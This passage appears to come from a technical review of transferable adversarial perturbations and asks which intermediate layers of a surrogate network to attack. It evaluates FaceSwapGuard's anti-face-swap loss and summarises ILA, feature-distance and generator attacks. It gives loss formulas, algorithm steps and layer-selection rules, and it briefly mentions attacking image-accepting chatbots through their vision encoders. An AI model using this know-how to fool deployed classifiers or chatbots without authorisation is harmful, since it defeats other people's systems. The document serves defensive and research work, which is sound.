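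The same should hold for any training task, and an experiment with facial expressions supports this. In *Challenging the Classical View* (2023), researchers trained a network to label expressions, then read out expressions from each of its layers, testing on a camera angle left out of the readout's training data. Accuracy rose from 20.40% on the raw pixels to 53.43% at the final layer. They also found that the network had developed representations of identity without being trained to recognise it. The training task thus determines which information is easiest to read out from the late layers, but those layers also retain other information.

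### Identity measured layer by layer

Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019) made the most direct measurement in face recognisers, in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*. They ran photos and video frames of 3,531 people through two recognisers, a ResNet-101 and an Inception-ResNet-v2, both trained only to identify people. They collected the activations at four or five depths in each.

For each depth they computed expressivity, their term for an estimate of the mutual information between the activations and an attribute, meaning how much the activations reveal about the attribute. To make the estimate, they trained a small second network to tell matched pairs of activations and attribute values from shuffled ones. The better the network can learn to do this, the higher the estimate. They repeated this training 16 times for each measurement and averaged the results.

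In both recognisers, identity had the lowest expressivity of the four attributes in the input image and the shallower layers, below yaw (how far the head is turned), sex and age. It then rose sharply between the last pooling layer and the final fully connected layer. Yaw went the other way. The table gives the values for the ResNet-101, with the error of a plain linear regression that Dhar and colleagues trained to predict yaw from the same layers:

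| Layer | Expressivity of yaw | Regression error for yaw |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution in the fourth stage | 1.36 | 11.42 |
| Convolution in the fifth stage | 1.48 | 8.64 |
| Last pooling layer | 1.23 | 11.57 |
| Final fully connected layer | 0.59 | 11.65 |

The regression was meant to check expressivity, but the two measures only partly agree. Expressivity halves between the last two layers while the regression error barely changes, so the final layer may discard less pose information than the first column suggests.

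Measurements during training are more consistent. In the final layer of the ResNet-101, the expressivity of yaw fell from 1.13 after 25,000 training steps to 0.59 after 200,000, and the regression error rose from 9.40 to 11.65. Identity became easier to read from the features over the same period. Age was still prominent at the end of training, partly because most photos in the test collection were taken within a short period, so a person's apparent age helps to identify them.

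These results are a problem for the summed loss. The output-only loss already uses the embedding, which the final fully connected layer produces. FaceSwapGuard adds earlier layers, where Dhar and colleagues found identity much harder to read. If FaceSwapGuard's surrogates resemble these two recognisers, the added terms mostly measure changes in something other than identity.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Dhar and colleagues sampled only a few channels of the convolutional layers, such as 42 of the 2,048 in the fifth stage, and may have missed identity information spread across the rest. But sampling cannot explain the final jump, because they used the whole of the last pooling layer. Second, the network computes each layer from the previous one, so a layer cannot contain information about a person that the previous layer lacked. Identity information must already be present in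 the pooling layer, in a form that the small estimating network could not easily use. Disturbing that layer could still destroy this information.

Other measurements also find that later layers tell people apart better, but they differ on how sudden the change is. *An Explainable Model-Agnostic Algorithm for CNN-based Biometrics Verification* (2023) reports the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common, at each layer of two networks. The rate started high and fell slowly with depth, with no sudden drop at the end. In MobileNetv2, it also rose and fell within each block of layers, and the layer with the lowest error in a block usually had few dimensions. Moving the first layer of a summed loss by one could therefore add a layer noticeably worse at telling people apart than its neighbours.

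Middle layers seem to be organised around how a face appears in the picture. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* (2020) compared a network's responses to 25 people, each seen in eight views. In layers 3 to 5 the responses grouped the images by view, so two strangers facing the same way produced more similar responses than one person seen from two angles. *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* (Grossman et al., 2019) altered the pictorial aspects of face images while keeping the person the same. This significantly changed the activations in the layers that best matched recordings from human face-selective brain areas.

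Late layers also hold information other than identity. *Deep Architectures for Face Attributes* (2016) reused a network that could identify 10,000 people, retraining it from various layers onwards for other tasks. Gender and ethnicity worked well from the second-to-last layer, whereas age and emotion did better when the retraining began earlier. *Facke* found that an ArcFace extractor's vectors for different photos of one person were not close enough, because they still varied with other attributes. A perturbation can therefore move even the embedding some distance without changing who the face appears to be.

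### The same test on networks that never learned identity

If depth alone made late layers carry identity, the late layers of a network trained for another task would carry it too. Marshalkin (2026) tested this in *Position*, a paper on age-estimation software, using 14 models that included age estimators, general image models and an ArcFace recogniser. He averaged each layer's feature map over its grid positions and compared pairs of photos by cosine similarity. He then set the threshold so that 1% of pairs of strangers passed as the same person, and counted how many pairs of the same person failed.

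On the easiest benchmark, ArcFace wrongly rejected 0.23% of same-person pairs. The age estimators rejected between 27% and 95%, even at each one's best layer. All of them rejected near 95% in their early layers, and some improved little with depth. A ResNet-50 trained to classify objects rejected 76%. Depth therefore does little to separate identities unless the network is trained to do so.

Marshalkin also trained a new reader on the frozen final features of each model, using photos labelled by person. This took the best age estimator from 27% to 2% on the same benchmark, and the object classifier from 76% to 9%. The features held enough identity information to separate people in easy photos, although comparing activations directly had missed most of it. On photos taken up to 30 years apart, the age estimator with the trained reader still rejected 67% of same-person pairs, against 2.4% for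 ArcFace. Marshalkin works for the company that makes this estimator and argues that such software cannot identify people, so the 2% result goes against his interest.

The plain comparison is the more relevant test for an attack, because FaceSwapGuard's distance also uses no model trained to extract identity from the activations. It counts any change in a layer's activations, whether or not the change is related to identity.

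### Encoding identity and fooling other encoders

Even a layer that encodes identity perfectly may be a poor one to attack. Encoding identity describes how one network responds to ordinary photos, which does not imply that attacking the layer will change how a second network responds to a perturbed photo, as a transferable attack must.

Li and Shao's maps of influential face regions suggest that noise may destroy the features one encoder relies on while leaving another encoder's match almost intact. The noise can also push the surrogate's activations into a state that no real face would produce, and measurements made on ordinary photos are a poor guide to that state.

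A middle layer may reveal little about identity when read directly but still be a good place to attack if most encoders build on the same intermediate features.

FaceSwapGuard's results show the difference between the two claims. ArcFace and FaceNet are both identity encoders, and Wang and colleagues used each as the surrogate, with the same loss and a budget of 9. They then scored SimSwap's faces with Face++, a commercial service whose internals they did not know. The face match rate was 6.7% for noise computed on ArcFace and 16.7% for noise computed on FaceNet. Wang and colleagues suggest that ArcFace did better because it shares a backbone, the main body of the network, with the encoders inside the swapping programs. The two surrogates were also trained on different photo collections, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Still, the claim that late layers carry identity would not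 predict that noise transfers better from one identity encoder than from another.

Finding out which layers to attack requires varying the layers in the loss and testing the noise on networks the attacker has not used. In image classification, where researchers have run many such experiments, noise tends to transfer best when the loss uses layers before the last ones.

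## Which depth transfers best

Comparing depths requires an attack that works on one layer at a time. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman et al., 2019) describes one, the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA). ILA starts from an adversarial image produced by an ordinary attack, then computes a second image that moves one chosen feature map further in the same direction.

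They expected this to help for two reasons. First, ordinary adversarial noise transfers far better than random noise, so it must move the features in a roughly useful direction. Second, the pixel budget limits the noise but not the change inside the network, so two perturbations of equal size in pixels can change a middle layer by very different amounts.

### ILA's losses and algorithm

Let x be the clean image, x′ the earlier adversarial image, x″ the new one, and F_l the feature map of the surrogate's layer l. ILA compares two feature changes:

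$$\Delta' = F_l(x')-F_l(x),\qquad \Delta''=F_l(x'')-F_l(x)$$

The first is the guide direction. The projection loss is the dot product of the two, written here as a quantity to maximise, with θ the angle between them:

$$L_{proj}=\Delta''\cdot\Delta'=\lVert\Delta''\rVert\,\lVert\Delta'\rVert\cos\theta$$

The guide direction stays fixed, so the loss grows when Δ″ gets longer or turns towards it. Suppose a layer had only two activations and the guide direction were (3, 1). A change of (6, 2) would score 20, while a change of (0, 10) would score only 10 despite being longer. A plain squared distance, like the one in FaceSwapGuard, would score the second change higher.

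The flexible loss separates length from direction and balances them with a weight α:

$$L_{flex}=\alpha\,\frac{\lVert\Delta''\rVert}{\lVert\Delta'\rVert}+\cos\theta$$

The attack then runs as follows:

1. Run an ordinary attack such as I-FGSM for 10 steps to get x′.
2. Record the guide direction Δ′ at layer l.
3. Go back to the clean image and set x″ = x.
4. Take a sign step on x″ that raises the loss, then clip it to the budget and the valid pixel range.
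5. Repeat step 4 until ten steps are done.

Huang and colleagues gave the ordinary attack 20 steps when they used it as the baseline, so both sides spent the same number.

Unlike FaceSwapGuard's distance, the projection loss needs no random start, because the dot product with a fixed guide direction generally has a non-zero gradient at the clean image. The flexible loss is undefined there, because its cosine divides by the length of Δ″, which is zero. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2018), which describes an earlier version of the attack, used the flexible loss and started from x′ instead.

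### Accuracy at each depth

The main experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and four classifiers with test accuracies between 94.6% and 95.6%. The perturbation budget was just under 4 on the 0–255 scale. With ResNet18 as the surrogate, 20 steps of I-FGSM cut GoogLeNet's accuracy to 58.6%, and ILA with the projection loss cut it to 35.8%. The corresponding accuracies were 44.4% and 27.5% for SENet18, and 45.8% and 27.7% for DenseNet121. The refined images were slightly weaker against ResNet18 itself, which labelled 7.6% of them correctly, compared with 3.3% of the I-FGSM images.

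Those ILA results come from one layer. The 2018 version gives the accuracy for every layer that the team tried, using the flexible loss with α = 3. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Layer of ResNet18 attacked | ResNet18 (surrogate) | SENet18 | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 12.3% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
| Its normalisation layer | 12.6% | 36.5% | 38.5% | 46.0% |
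| Stage 1 | 15.4% | 42.6% | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| Stage 2 | 12.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| Stage 3 | 7.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 36.1% |
| Stage 4 | 5.5% | 42.4% | 43.2% | 57.0% |
| Class scores | 6.0% | 43.4% | 44.9% | 58.0% |
| I-FGSM alone | 3.3% | 44.4% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

ResNet18 has four stages, each a group of layers that work at the same grid size. Attacking the third stage transferred best to all three targets. Attacking the fourth barely improved on I-FGSM and transferred worse than attacking even the first convolution. On ResNet18 itself, the surrogate, the order was nearly reversed, and the last two layers gave the strongest refined images. Choosing a layer by its success on the surrogate would therefore lead to one that hardly transfers.

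Transfer also drops sharply at deep layers with other surrogates, but the drop starts at a different depth. With GoogLeNet as the surrogate, attacking its second-to-last block reduced ResNet18's accuracy to 35.2%, while attacking the last block reduced it only to 58.2%, a weaker attack than I-FGSM alone (55.9%). With momentum as the starting attack, applying ILA at ResNet18's last two layers made transfer worse. GoogLeNet's accuracy was 53.2% and 54.7%, compared with 45.1% for the momentum attack without ILA.

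ILA's gain depends on the starting attack. At the third stage, it improved the result on GoogLeNet by 22.8 points when starting from I-FGSM, but by only 7.4 when starting from momentum. Starting from momentum also gave a slightly weaker final result (37.7% against 35.8%), although momentum transfers better than I-FGSM when used alone. The general pattern did not hold when Huang and colleagues started from the one-step FGSM. ResNet18's final layer was then the best one to attack for SENet18, and within 1.3 points of the best for the other two targets.

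At its best settings, the flexible loss did about one point better than the projection loss. The best α differed between networks and took a lot of tuning to find, so Huang and colleagues recommend the projection loss for use without tuning.

### The latest-peak rule

An attacker who cannot test on the target needs some way to choose the layer from the surrogate alone. Huang and colleagues propose one based on how much further ILA moves each layer than the starting attack did. After running ILA on layer l, they compute this ratio at every layer j of the surrogate:

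$$d(j)=\frac{\lVert F_j(x'')-F_j(x)\rVert}{\lVert F_j(x')-F_j(x)\rVert}$$

The disturbance, plotted against layer j, usually peaks at the attacked layer. When the attacked layer is too close to the output, the peak disappears, because the starting attack has already moved the last layers about as far as it can. The rule is to attack the latest layer that still produces a peak, which for ResNet18 is the third stage.

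With I-FGSM as the starting attack, the rule picked the best layer for every target when ResNet18, SENet18 or DenseNet121 was the surrogate. With GoogLeNet as the surrogate, the layer it picked was at most 1.3 points worse than the best one. The rule did less well in one case with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower optimisation method. The layer it picked on GoogLeNet left DenseNet121 with 58.3% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for the best layer.

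Huang and colleagues evaluated the rule on the same four networks in which they had noticed the pattern, so the figures don't measure how well it predicts the best layer of a new network. The layer it gives also varies with the details of the attack. For DenseNet121, the rule gave the last dense block with the flexible loss in 2018, and the layer just before it with the projection loss in 2019.

### Why the best layer is late but not last

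According to the 2018 version, networks build up features from simple to complex, and separately trained networks learn similar early features. Their features begin to diverge at some depth, so the best layer to attack is the latest one whose features are still common to other models.

A test on single channels gives this account some support. The team attacked each of the 256 channels in ResNet18's third stage separately and tested the noise on GoogLeNet. Channels whose activations varied more across the dataset produced noise that transferred better. The team treats variance as a sign of how much information a channel carries, and infers that channels with more information are more likely to carry something other networks share. They did not measure what the networks share.

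The 2019 version explains the best layer by three factors that change with depth.

**Alignment with the best transfer direction.** Huang and colleagues define this direction with a large set M of different networks. It is the direction of the allowed perturbation that fools the most of them:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty<\varepsilon}\ \sum_{m\in M}\big[m(x')\neq m(x)\big],\qquad \mathrm{BTD}=\frac{x^{*}-x}{\lVert x^{*}-x\rVert}$$

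"Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack" estimates the direction that transfers best using noise computed to fool all four of its CIFAR-10 networks at once. In ResNet18's feature maps, the angle between the change caused by I-FGSM and the change caused by this noise shrinks with depth, so I-FGSM is a better guide for the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) at layers nearer the output. When the four-network noise replaced I-FGSM as the guide, ILA became much stronger at early layers, where I-FGSM had been a poor guide, and changed little at late ones. A real attacker could not use this noise, because it was computed on the target models.

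The projection loss approximates the boundary between right and wrong labels as a flat surface perpendicular to the guide direction. Deeper layers have fewer nonlinear operations between them and the output, so the approximation improves with depth, which helps the attack.

At the last layer, the surrogate's decision boundary is exactly flat. Huang and colleagues compare it with the boundary given by a majority vote of many networks, which a transferable attack has to cross. In earlier layers, they expect the vote's boundary to be flatter than the surrogate's because averaging smooths out the quirks of individual networks. The vote's boundary can't be flatter than one that is already exactly flat, so in the last layers a linear approximation fits the surrogate but not the other networks.

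The first two factors favour later layers, but the third reverses the trend near the output. Only the second matters on the surrogate, which would explain why ILA was strongest there at the last layers.

Huang and colleagues tested the third factor by adding three linear layers before ResNet18's last layer. They made one version with activation functions after the new layers and one without, which left the end of the network as one long linear stretch. As the attacked layer moved towards the output, ILA weakened more slowly in the version with activation functions. It was also weaker in the earlier layers of that version, as expected from the second factor.

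The result fits the explanation, but Huang and colleagues claim only that extreme linearity is "associated with" poor performance. The test covers one architecture. The two versions are separately trained networks, and their late layers, besides having different shapes, may have learned different features.

The first two factors do not carry over directly to FaceSwapGuard, because both concern how well a guide direction substitutes for the right one, and FaceSwapGuard's summed distance has no guide direction. The 2018 explanation, that networks share features up to a certain depth, would apply to any loss on feature maps.

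### Refining TAP's images at one layer

Huang and colleagues also ran ILA on images from TAP, an attack that maximises the feature change at all layers together. They used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of about 15 and 5,000 ImageNet photos. Twenty steps of TAP left Inception-v4 with 21.5% accuracy and Inception-ResNet-v2 with 26.0%. After ILA, accuracy was 16.3% and 21.7%.

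Ten steps of ILA on one layer, after TAP, did more than ten further steps of TAP. This doesn't mean that one layer beats all layers, because ILA took its guide direction from TAP's images. The comparison is also limited because Huang and colleagues had no access to TAP's code and rebuilt the attack themselves. They also report ILA at the layer that did best when tested on the target models, and an attacker who had never seen those models could not have chosen it that way.

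Their CIFAR-10 results allow a rougher comparison, in which ILA uses neither TAP as its guide nor a layer chosen on the targets. Starting from I-FGSM and using the layer given by the latest-peak rule, ILA left the targets with lower accuracy than TAP did for all 12 surrogate-target pairs, by 3.1 to 9.2 points. Both attacks used 20 steps, but ILA also had a guide direction and a larger step size, so the number of layers was not the only difference.

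The layer that worked best on Inception-v3 was an early one, the last plain convolution before the first Inception module. GoogLeNet, an older network of the same family, had two good depths on CIFAR-10, the pooling layer after its first two modules and a layer near the end. Their results differed by only a point or two. Late-middle layers are therefore a good first guess, but they aren't always the best choice.

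ILA is no longer among the strongest feature-based attacks. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues found that the leading ones separate features specific to the surrogate from those other models are likely to share, instead of treating all features in a layer alike.

### Layers that separate classes but differ from the output

In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues looked for measurable properties of the layers that transfer best. Their attack also uses a single layer, but it is targeted and does not need an earlier adversarial image.

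For each layer l they wanted to probe and each class c, they trained a small neural network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. Its input was the surrogate's feature map, and its output was an estimate of the probability that the photo belonged to class c. The attack then searches for the noise δ that maximises this probability for the chosen wrong class:

$$\max_{\delta}\ p\big(y=y_{tgt}\mid f_l(x+\delta)\big)$$

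A variant adds a term that rewards moving the features away from where they started:

$$\max_{\delta}\ p\big(y=y_{tgt}\mid f_l(x+\delta)\big)+\eta\,\frac{\lVert f_l(x+\delta)-f_l(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert_2}$$

Inkawhich and colleagues tested the attacks on ImageNet at ε = 16 with random target classes, computing the noise on DenseNet-121 and measuring how often ResNet-50 output the chosen class. The rate was 2.2% for a momentum attack on the class scores, 18.1% for the one-layer attack, and 30.9% for its variant. The last two rates come from the best layer, which they found by trying layers across the network's depth. Success varied with depth in the same way for every target model they tested, so one spare model would be enough to find the best layer.

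They then compared the best layers with the others in three ways.

- **Effect on the target.** They measured how much the noise raised the chosen class's probability at each depth of the target network. Noise aimed at the surrogate's class scores had its largest effect at the surrogate's last layers but not at the target's. Noise from early layers faded with depth, although it still caused many ordinary errors. Noise from the best layers raised the probability throughout.
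- **Agreement with the surrogate's output.** For 500 photos, they compared the small networks' predictions at each layer with the surrogate's own predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Agreement was weak in early layers and strong in late ones. The best layers sat just before it began to rise sharply.
- **Separation between classes.** They counted the tiny steps needed to push a photo's features into another class with 99.9% confidence, and subtracted the number needed to reach that confidence in its own class. DenseNet-121, the best surrogate, generally had the most separated classes, and VGG19, by far the worst, had the least.

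They conclude that the best layers separate the classes well but are still only weakly tied to the surrogate's final output. They argue that later layers mostly process class information in ways specific to that network. They never varied a layer's class separation or its tie to the output to see whether transfer changed, so the evidence is a correlation across three networks. The result agrees with that of Huang and colleagues, who used a different attack on different images and found that the last layers serve the surrogate's own decision.

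The experiment most relevant to FaceSwapGuard is in an appendix, where Inkawhich and colleagues dropped the small networks and maximised only the second term above, the relative distance between clean and perturbed features at one layer. This loss differs from FaceSwapGuard's only in its normalisation, its lack of a cosine term and its use of a single layer. In untargeted attacks on VGG19, it narrowly beat every other attack with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, but with ResNet-50 it did worse than the version that also uses the class probabilities. Its success also depended heavily on depth, and the layers that were best for targeted attacks were again among the good ones. The advantage of late-middle layers therefore doesn't depend on having a guide direction.

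### Generators trained on one middle layer

The attacks so far search for new noise for every image. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, train a network once to produce it. This generator takes a photo and outputs a perturbed version in a single pass, which the attacker clips to the budget. During training, its only objective is to make one feature map of a fixed classifier as different as possible from the clean one:

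$$L_{feat}=\lVert f_l(x)-f_l(\hat{x})\rVert_F^2$$

Here x̂ is the clipped image, and the double bars with F stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This is the squared-error part of one term in FaceSwapGuard's sum, before averaging.

Two rival methods, GAP and CDA, train generators of the same design with losses on the classifier's output. Comparing them comes close to a direct test of one middle layer against the output alone. Nakka and Salzmann trained all three on ImageNet photos with each of five surrogates, at ε = 10, and counted how often the noise changed the label given by an unseen architecture. They repeated the test under harder conditions:

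| What the attacker lacks | GAP | CDA | One middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target architecture | 73.5% | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| Also the target's photos, with comics instead | 76.9% | 80.5% | 90.8% |
| Also the target's photos, with paintings instead | 72.9% | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| Also the target's photos, with chest X-rays instead | 41.2% | 40.6% | 62.0% |

The last three rows average over all targets, including the surrogates themselves, so the fair comparison is between columns, not rows. In the hardest setting, where the surrogate was trained on chest X-rays, the middle-layer loss still changed 68.5% of ImageNet labels on average, compared with 59.0% for GAP and 50.0% for CDA.

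The noise also transferred to object detectors, which locate things in a photo as well as naming them. In Nakka and Salzmann's tests at ε = 16, noise from generators trained on ImageNet classifiers cut the detectors' mean average precision, a standard score, from 62.7 to 9.3. CDA's noise cut it to 14.4.

The proposed explanation for why middle layers transfer best is based on pictures of what individual filters respond to. Early filters respond to edges and colours, and attacking them took a larger perturbation budget. The last filters respond to whole objects and depend on the architecture and task, so attacking them worked well on the surrogate and poorly elsewhere. Middle filters respond to textures, which look similar across networks. Visual similarity is a loose measure, but the explanation fits the transfer results across all three kinds of change.

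Nakka and Salzmann tried about five blocks of layers per network and, like Inkawhich and colleagues, found that the best block did not depend on the target. They add that attacking several layers together might work better but would require tuning the combination. *NAT* (2025), which builds on their method, notes that choosing the layer requires at least one held-out model besides the surrogate. *NAT* narrows the loss from a whole layer to a single neuron. It trains 512 generators on VGG16, one for each neuron of the layer that Nakka and Salzmann recommend, and keeps the 40 that transfer best.

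### Vision transformers and other recent work

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes them through a stack of similar layers that let every patch use information from every other. Its feature maps don't shrink in stages as they do in most convolutional networks, so the depth that transfers best could be quite different.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, trained generators against DINO and MAE, two transformers that had learned from unlabelled photos. They tried layers 1 to 11. Transfer generally rose with depth but fell at layer 11, the last one, so they used layer 10. They attribute the fall to the last layer being specialised for the training task.

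A transformer layer compares patches by computing a query and a key for each one. Attacking the queries and keys worked better than attacking the layer's output, especially for MAE. A loss defined on "the feature map of layer i" would exclude that option.

Their results also suggest that a middle-layer loss that works well on one architecture may work poorly on another. They compared CDA, which uses the classifier's output, with BIA, which, like Nakka and Salzmann's method, attacks one chosen layer. With the convolutional network DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, BIA fooled Inception-v3 75.4% of the time and CDA 67.6%. With a transformer trained on labelled photos as the surrogate, BIA fooled it only 31.6% of the time and CDA 81.8%. An unsuitable layer could explain BIA's drop as easily as the loss itself.

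Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, found that attacking the last layers worked best. They perturbed photos to change the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer, and then tested a classifier that uses those features. Its accuracy was 96.3% on clean photos. It fell to 49.9% when they attacked the patch features of the first layer, 18.7% for the third, 72.6% for the fifth and 0.1% for the twelfth and last. They had no explanation for why attacks on the middle layers were weaker.

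This result doesn't contradict the other studies, because the attacked encoder here was the surrogate itself. The classifier takes its input from the last layer, so disturbing that layer is the most direct way to cause an error. ILA was also strongest at the late layers when Huang and colleagues tested it on its own surrogate. This advantage can disappear when the encoder is retrained. Pulfer and colleagues found that noise computed on DINOv2's output features left a classifier with 0.2% accuracy on the unchanged encoder, but accuracy under the same noise was 92.4% after the encoder was fully retrained for the task.

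*Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) attacks networks that classify 3D point clouds. With DGCNN as the surrogate, the second of its four convolutional layers transferred best, and the paper attributes the weaker results from the third and fourth to overfitting to the surrogate. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) attacks chatbots that accept images, using several vision encoders as surrogates. It argues that using only the final embedding limits transfer, and it picks intermediate layers whose gradients are consistent across encoders. It avoids neighbouring layers because their features are often redundant.

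### What this implies for a sum over the last layers

Studies with different attacks, images and goals agree closely on where the best layer of a residual or densely connected network lies:

| Surrogate | Source | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Huang and colleagues | Third of four stages |
| ResNet-50 | Inkawhich and colleagues | Third of four stages, fifth block of six |
| ResNet152 | Nakka and Salzmann | End of the third of four stages |
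| DenseNet121 | Huang and colleagues | Just after the third of four dense blocks |
| DenseNet121 | Inkawhich and colleagues | End of the third of four dense blocks |
| VGG16 | Nakka and Salzmann | Start of the fourth of five groups |
| DINO and MAE transformers | Wu and colleagues | Second-to-last layer |

FaceSwapGuard does not state the layer at which its sum starts, and for a residual encoder that layer determines whether the sum includes any of the third stage. A ResNet-50, for example, has four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, with three convolutions in each block. A sum over its last five convolutions would stay within the fourth stage, where ILA on ResNet18 gained almost nothing over an output-only attack. A sum over its last five blocks would also include the last two blocks of the third stage, one of which Inkawhich and colleagues found best.

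The third stage may have little effect on FaceSwapGuard's loss, because the sum is unnormalised and a later layer can dominate it. The loss behaves much like an attack on a single middle layer if the third-stage maps dominate, and like an attack on the layers that transferred worst if the fourth stage does.

These results come from classifiers. An identity encoder outputs an embedding instead of class scores, so its last layers might be less specialised than a classifier's. But the fourth stage of ResNet18, which comes before the class scores, also transferred poorly, so removing the class scores alone would not be enough to make the last layers transfer well.

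The late layers could still be the right choice if the swapping program uses the same encoder as the defender. The defender would then be attacking the surrogate itself, which is where late layers did best for Huang and colleagues and for Pulfer and colleagues. This may partly explain FaceSwapGuard's stronger results with ArcFace, which its developers attribute to a backbone shared with the swapping programs. A defender who doesn't know the encoder has more reason to include earlier layers.

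A defender without access to any swapping program could look for a starting layer by applying the latest-peak rule to the encoder. The defender would run an ordinary embedding attack, refine its result with ILA at each block, and note the last block that still shows a peak. However, the rule was designed for attacks that follow a guide direction, and a summed distance has none. ILA's large gains come from changing the layer and the direction together, so they do not show how well a feature distance at the same layer would work without the guide.

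## Size, direction and importance of the feature change

A squared distance between two feature maps rewards only the size of the change, while ILA's projection loss also rewards its direction, so ILA's gains could come from either or both. Suppose a layer has two activations and other networks use only the first, so that the useful direction is (1, 0). Four possible feature changes score as follows:

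| Feature change | Squared distance | Projection on the guide | Cosine with the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 2 | 0.71 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 |

The distance is largest for the useless change. The projection is the same for (2, 2) and (2, 0), and the cosine is the same for (2, 0) and a change in the same direction that is a tenth as large.

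Experiments on image classifiers have compared these options, mostly with attacks that share one formula:

$$\max_{x'}\ \big(F_l(x')-F_l(x)\big)\cdot w\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here x′ is the image under construction, F_l is the feature map of the surrogate's layer l, and w is a vector with one number for each activation. ILA sets w to the feature change of an earlier adversarial image. Later attacks mostly differ in how they choose w.

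### Learning the direction from the attack's own steps

ILA uses only the last image of the starting attack. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, use every image along the way:

1. Run I-FGSM on the class scores for 10 steps and keep the image from each step.
2. For each image, record the feature change d_t from the clean photo and the cross-entropy loss l_t.
3. Fit a linear map w that predicts the loss from the feature change.
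4. Search within the pixel budget for the image whose feature change has the highest predicted loss.

Step 3 is a ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty λ on large weights:

$$\min_w\ \sum_t \big(w\cdot d_t-l_t\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

A layer has far more activations than the attack has steps, so a great many maps would fit the data equally well without the penalty. Small values of λ worked badly, and Li, Guo and Chen let it go to infinity in their main experiments. The direction of w then becomes a simple sum:

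$$w\ \propto\ \sum_t l_t\,d_t$$

This is the sum of the recorded feature changes, each weighted by the loss it caused. With a single recorded step, it reduces to ILA.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget just under 8, I-FGSM fooled ten other ImageNet classifiers 25.3% of the time on average. ILA raised this to 56.5% and the learned direction to 60.4%. The learned direction's advantage over ILA nearly disappeared at a budget of about 25, where both exceeded 94%.

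I-FGSM's images transferred better the longer it ran, but they worked best as starting points for ILA after about 10 steps. Li, Guo and Chen infer that the early steps overfit less to the surrogate than later ones. Their method moved the surrogate's features further than ILA did but raised the surrogate's loss slightly less, so an attacker judging by that loss alone would have preferred ILA.

### Removing size, then removing direction

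Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*, extended this work and tested size and direction separately. They compared I-FGSM with three ways of fitting w and found that the attacks with larger feature changes also transferred better. The same held when they varied the settings of a single regression method.

That is a correlation, and a better direction could produce both the larger change and the better transfer. They therefore removed the reward for size by dividing the feature change by its own length:

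$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{F_l(x')-F_l(x)}{\lVert F_l(x')-F_l(x)\rVert_2}\cdot \tilde w$$

Here w̃ is a map fitted to feature changes that they had rescaled in the same way. In another test they kept the reward for size but spoiled the direction, by fitting w to the effects of random noise instead of an attack's steps. The table gives average success on ten unseen classifiers, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

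| Attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM on the class scores | 11.7% | 27.5% | 48.4% |
| ILA | 27.3% | 60.0% | 87.5% |
| Ridge regression | 30.6% | 63.4% | 88.6% |
| Ridge regression, size not rewarded | 14.4% | 25.7% | 31.5% |
| Ridge regression, fitted to random noise | 6.8% | 21.3% | 51.1% |

When the objective was normalised so that it no longer rewarded the size of the feature change, the attack did worse than plain I-FGSM at budgets of 8 and 16 and only slightly better at 4. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 added 25 points to the ordinary version and 6 to the normalised one. A likely reason is that a tiny change in the right direction already maximises the normalised objective, so using the extra budget doesn't increase it.

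A larger feature change was also not enough on its own. At ε = 8, the guides fitted to random noise produced feature changes with an average length of 2,078, compared with 1,921 for I-FGSM, but fooled the unseen classifiers less often. They did slightly better than I-FGSM only at ε = 16. Guides drawn at random in the feature space did even worse, with success rates of 35.0% at ε = 16 and 12.3% at ε = 8. Guo and colleagues suggest that such directions may not correspond to anything an image can produce.

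### Staying on the guide direction

The projection formula gives (2, 2) and (2, 0) the same score, so it does not penalize a search for drifting away from the guide direction while raising the projection. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this drift in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*. They used two VGG-19 classifiers that shared their lower layers, computed a guide direction on one, and recorded the other's loss for feature changes with different projections and angles to the guide.

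Among changes with similar projections, those that deviated more from the guide's direction caused less loss on the target. ILA's feature change had a cosine of about 0.90 with its guide, and this small deviation made it weaker than shorter changes that pointed exactly along the guide. The shared lower layers made the comparison clean but also favoured the guide, because the target was certain to use the same features.

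Their remedy, intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), has no separate guide. Split the surrogate into a lower part h, which produces the feature map, and an upper part g, which turns the map into class scores. ILPD shrinks the feature change by a factor γ before passing it to the upper part, and maximises the ordinary cross-entropy loss L of the result:

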